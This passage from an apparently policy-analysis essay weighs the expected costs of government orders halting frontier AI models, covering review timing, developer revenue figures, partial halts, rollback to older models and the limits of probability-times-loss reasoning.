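| No halt | 0.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 45-day halt, no review | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Review that lifts only mistaken halts | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Review that also lifts 10% of warranted halts | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1.08 | 1.66 |

Lifting a halt on day 10 saves 35 days, or $1.05 billion, so one missed disaster cancels the savings from about 48 lifted halts. When *p* is high, more of the halts under review are warranted, so the reviewer more often lifts a warranted one by mistake.

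This is a poor reason to abolish reviews in the most serious cases. The reviewer in the example applies the same standard however strong the original evidence was. Lifting a halt on day 10 makes sense only if the remaining chance of harm is below 1.05 ÷ 50 = 2.1%. When *p* starts at 15%, the halts this reviewer lifts still carry about a 2.1% chance of harm. A reviewer who lifted halts only when the chance was below 2.1% would never raise the expected cost. The law could require an early review of every halt, and stronger proof of safety where the original evidence of danger was strong.

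### Choosing the day of the review

An earlier review shortens mistaken halts, but the reviewer has less evidence and may lift more of the warranted ones. If *p* is 5%, holding the review a day sooner saves about $23 million on average, while each extra percentage point of warranted halts wrongly lifted costs about $24 million. Holding it a day sooner is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than about one percentage point to that error rate. The limit is almost five points if *p* is 1%, and only about a fifth of a point if *p* is 20%. So an official who acts on weak evidence should face a review sooner, as the Supreme Court's cases on delayed hearings also suggest.

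By this measure the FRONTIER Act's hearing comes late. If a decision on day 31 ended 80% of mistaken halts, mistaken halts would last almost 34 days on average and cost $1.01 billion, about twice as much as with a day-10 review. A request to rescind, answered on day 15, would lower the cost to $0.63 billion if it also ended 80% of them, but the Secretary who ordered the halt decides both the request and the outcome of the hearing.

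An economic argument about irreversible investment also supports acting before all the evidence is in. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which concerns businesses adopting AI, explains that a firm should usually require more than a positive expected return before making such an investment, because waiting lets it learn more. An official can lift a halt after ten days, but nobody can undo an attack or recall published weights, so halting first often keeps more choices open. The paper also warns that keeping a choice open is useful only if someone later makes a real decision, so a reviewer who always approves the halt adds nothing.

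A halt also has to produce information. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI laboratory that can pause to do safety research. In the model, a month's delay is worthwhile only if what the laboratory learns reduces later danger by more than the danger it faces while waiting. In one example, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, but each further month helps less. Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and a developer ordered to stop may learn less than one that chose to pause. Still, a halt order should specify which tests must be run before the review, and by whom.

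### Whether $30 million a day is realistic

Anthropic's revenue was $11,555 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $16,956 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $127 million and $184 million a day. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a more recent figure of $81 billion a year. Run-rate revenue is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026), so this is about $222 million a day. OpenAI had about $50 billion in annualized revenue at the end of November, or about $137 million a day, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

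The illustrative $30 million a day is therefore far too low for an order that stops all of a leading developer's sales, but plausible for a halt of one model among several. If a halt stopped all of Anthropic's sales, 45 days at the third-quarter rate would cost $8.3 billion. Against a $50 billion loss, the break-even chance of harm would rise from 2.7% to about 17%, or to 7% with a day-10 review that lifted only mistaken halts. Even the review that wrongly lifted 10% of warranted halts would lower the expected cost as long as *p* was below about 54%, because each day it cut from a halt would save much more money.

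Lost revenue is only a rough measure of the loss. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion, more than its revenue. More than half of its expenses over the first nine months of the year went to computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A halted developer would still pay for much of its computing power, but it could use the idle machines to train new models or run old ones. If its customers moved to a competitor, the competitor's gain would offset part of the loss to the economy.

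At $30 million a day, the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline in June would have cost $570 million, about 5% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. The true figure may be lower, because the company's other models stayed available and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22. That quarter was the company's only profitable one of the last seven, but quarterly totals can't show what it would have earned without the halt.

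### Halting less than the whole model

An official can reduce *c* by stopping only the dangerous use. Suppose a quarter of a model's revenue comes from software security work, and the official blocks only that. The daily cost falls to $7.5 million, or $0.34 billion over 45 days. If some users get around the block, so that it removes only 60% of the danger, its expected benefit still exceeds its cost against a $50 billion loss once *p* exceeds 1.1%. A full halt would remove the other 40% for another $1.01 billion, which is worth paying only if *p* exceeds 5.1%. The partial halt is the better choice when *p* is between 1.1% and 5.1%.

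Going back to an earlier model can have a similar effect. If the older model keeps two-thirds of the value that a full halt would destroy, *c* falls from $30 million to $10 million and the 45-day cost falls to $0.45 billion. The break-even probability against a $50 billion loss drops to 0.9%. Against a $1 billion loss, a full halt would always cost more than it would save, but going back to the older model is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 45%. This requires that the older model not share the danger and that customers have already tested it on their own work.

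A narrow order doesn't always limit the disruption. The June order against foreign users became a full shutdown because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A halt law should therefore require developers to be able to cut off particular users and functions, and to keep an earlier version ready. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could also tie a restriction to a missing safeguard, for example by banning security work until the developer installs a certain filter. The developer could then shorten the halt by installing the filter quickly.

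Partial halts also let officials keep learning from the model's use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by using a technology more widely. It finds that the safest policy for a regulator who doesn't know exactly what the developer knows or wants is to cap how fast the technology can expand and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. An AI regulator could similarly readmit users in stages after a halt. The paper assumes that nobody can scale a technology back down, which is true of published weights but not of a model that the developer runs on its own computers.

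### What the sum leaves out

The sum covers only money, not deaths. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued preventing a death at roughly $13 million. At that value, 50 deaths come to $650 million, less than half the cost of the 45-day halt. Few officials would leave a model running for that reason if they were sure it would kill 50 people. They could look for a cheaper halt, or decide that the law should give lives more weight.

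A halt may cause a customer such as a hospital to lose much more than it pays for the model, especially if it has no replacement. If customers' extra losses came to $20 million a day, *c* would rise to $50 million and the break-even for an unreviewed 45-day halt would rise to 4.5%. A few customers might account for most of the harm, so exempting them could save more than shortening the halt for everyone.

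**Irreversible losses.** Multiplying probability by loss treats a 1% chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $500 million. A society could recover from the smaller loss every year but perhaps never from the larger one, which is a reason to halt even when the probability of harm is below the break-even point. But a start-up that goes bankrupt during a mistaken halt may not recover either.

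If attackers can switch to a competitor's model, a halt prevents only part of the loss. If half the harm would happen anyway, the break-even for a 45-day halt doubles to 5.4%. A developer could also lose its lead during a long halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreed pause in which the time a rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six after two years of compliance. A 45-day halt is much shorter, but repeated 90-day renewals could have a similar effect, and a rival that kept working would probably catch up faster than one that had also paused.

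**Poor estimates of *p*.** Officials may have little basis for choosing between 0.5% and 5%. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists licensing auditors and reviewing incident reports among the duties of the official who would advise on emergency orders, and the new rules are due within 180 days. If officials estimate 5% when the true chance is 0.5%, an unreviewed halt costs $1.10 billion more than doing nothing, while a halt with the imperfect day-10 review costs $0.29 billion more. If they do nothing when the true chance is 5%, the expected cost is $1.70 billion higher than with the reviewed halt. No review will correct a failure to act, and bank regulators' record suggests that officials often act late.

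A developer that expects halts may install better controls and keep an older model ready, which lowers *c*. But it may also avoid tests that could reveal a danger, or encourage hospitals to depend on its newest model so that a halt looks too harmful. Officials should therefore be wary of treating the developer's estimate of *c* as a reason not to act, particularly if *c* is high because the developer failed to prepare.
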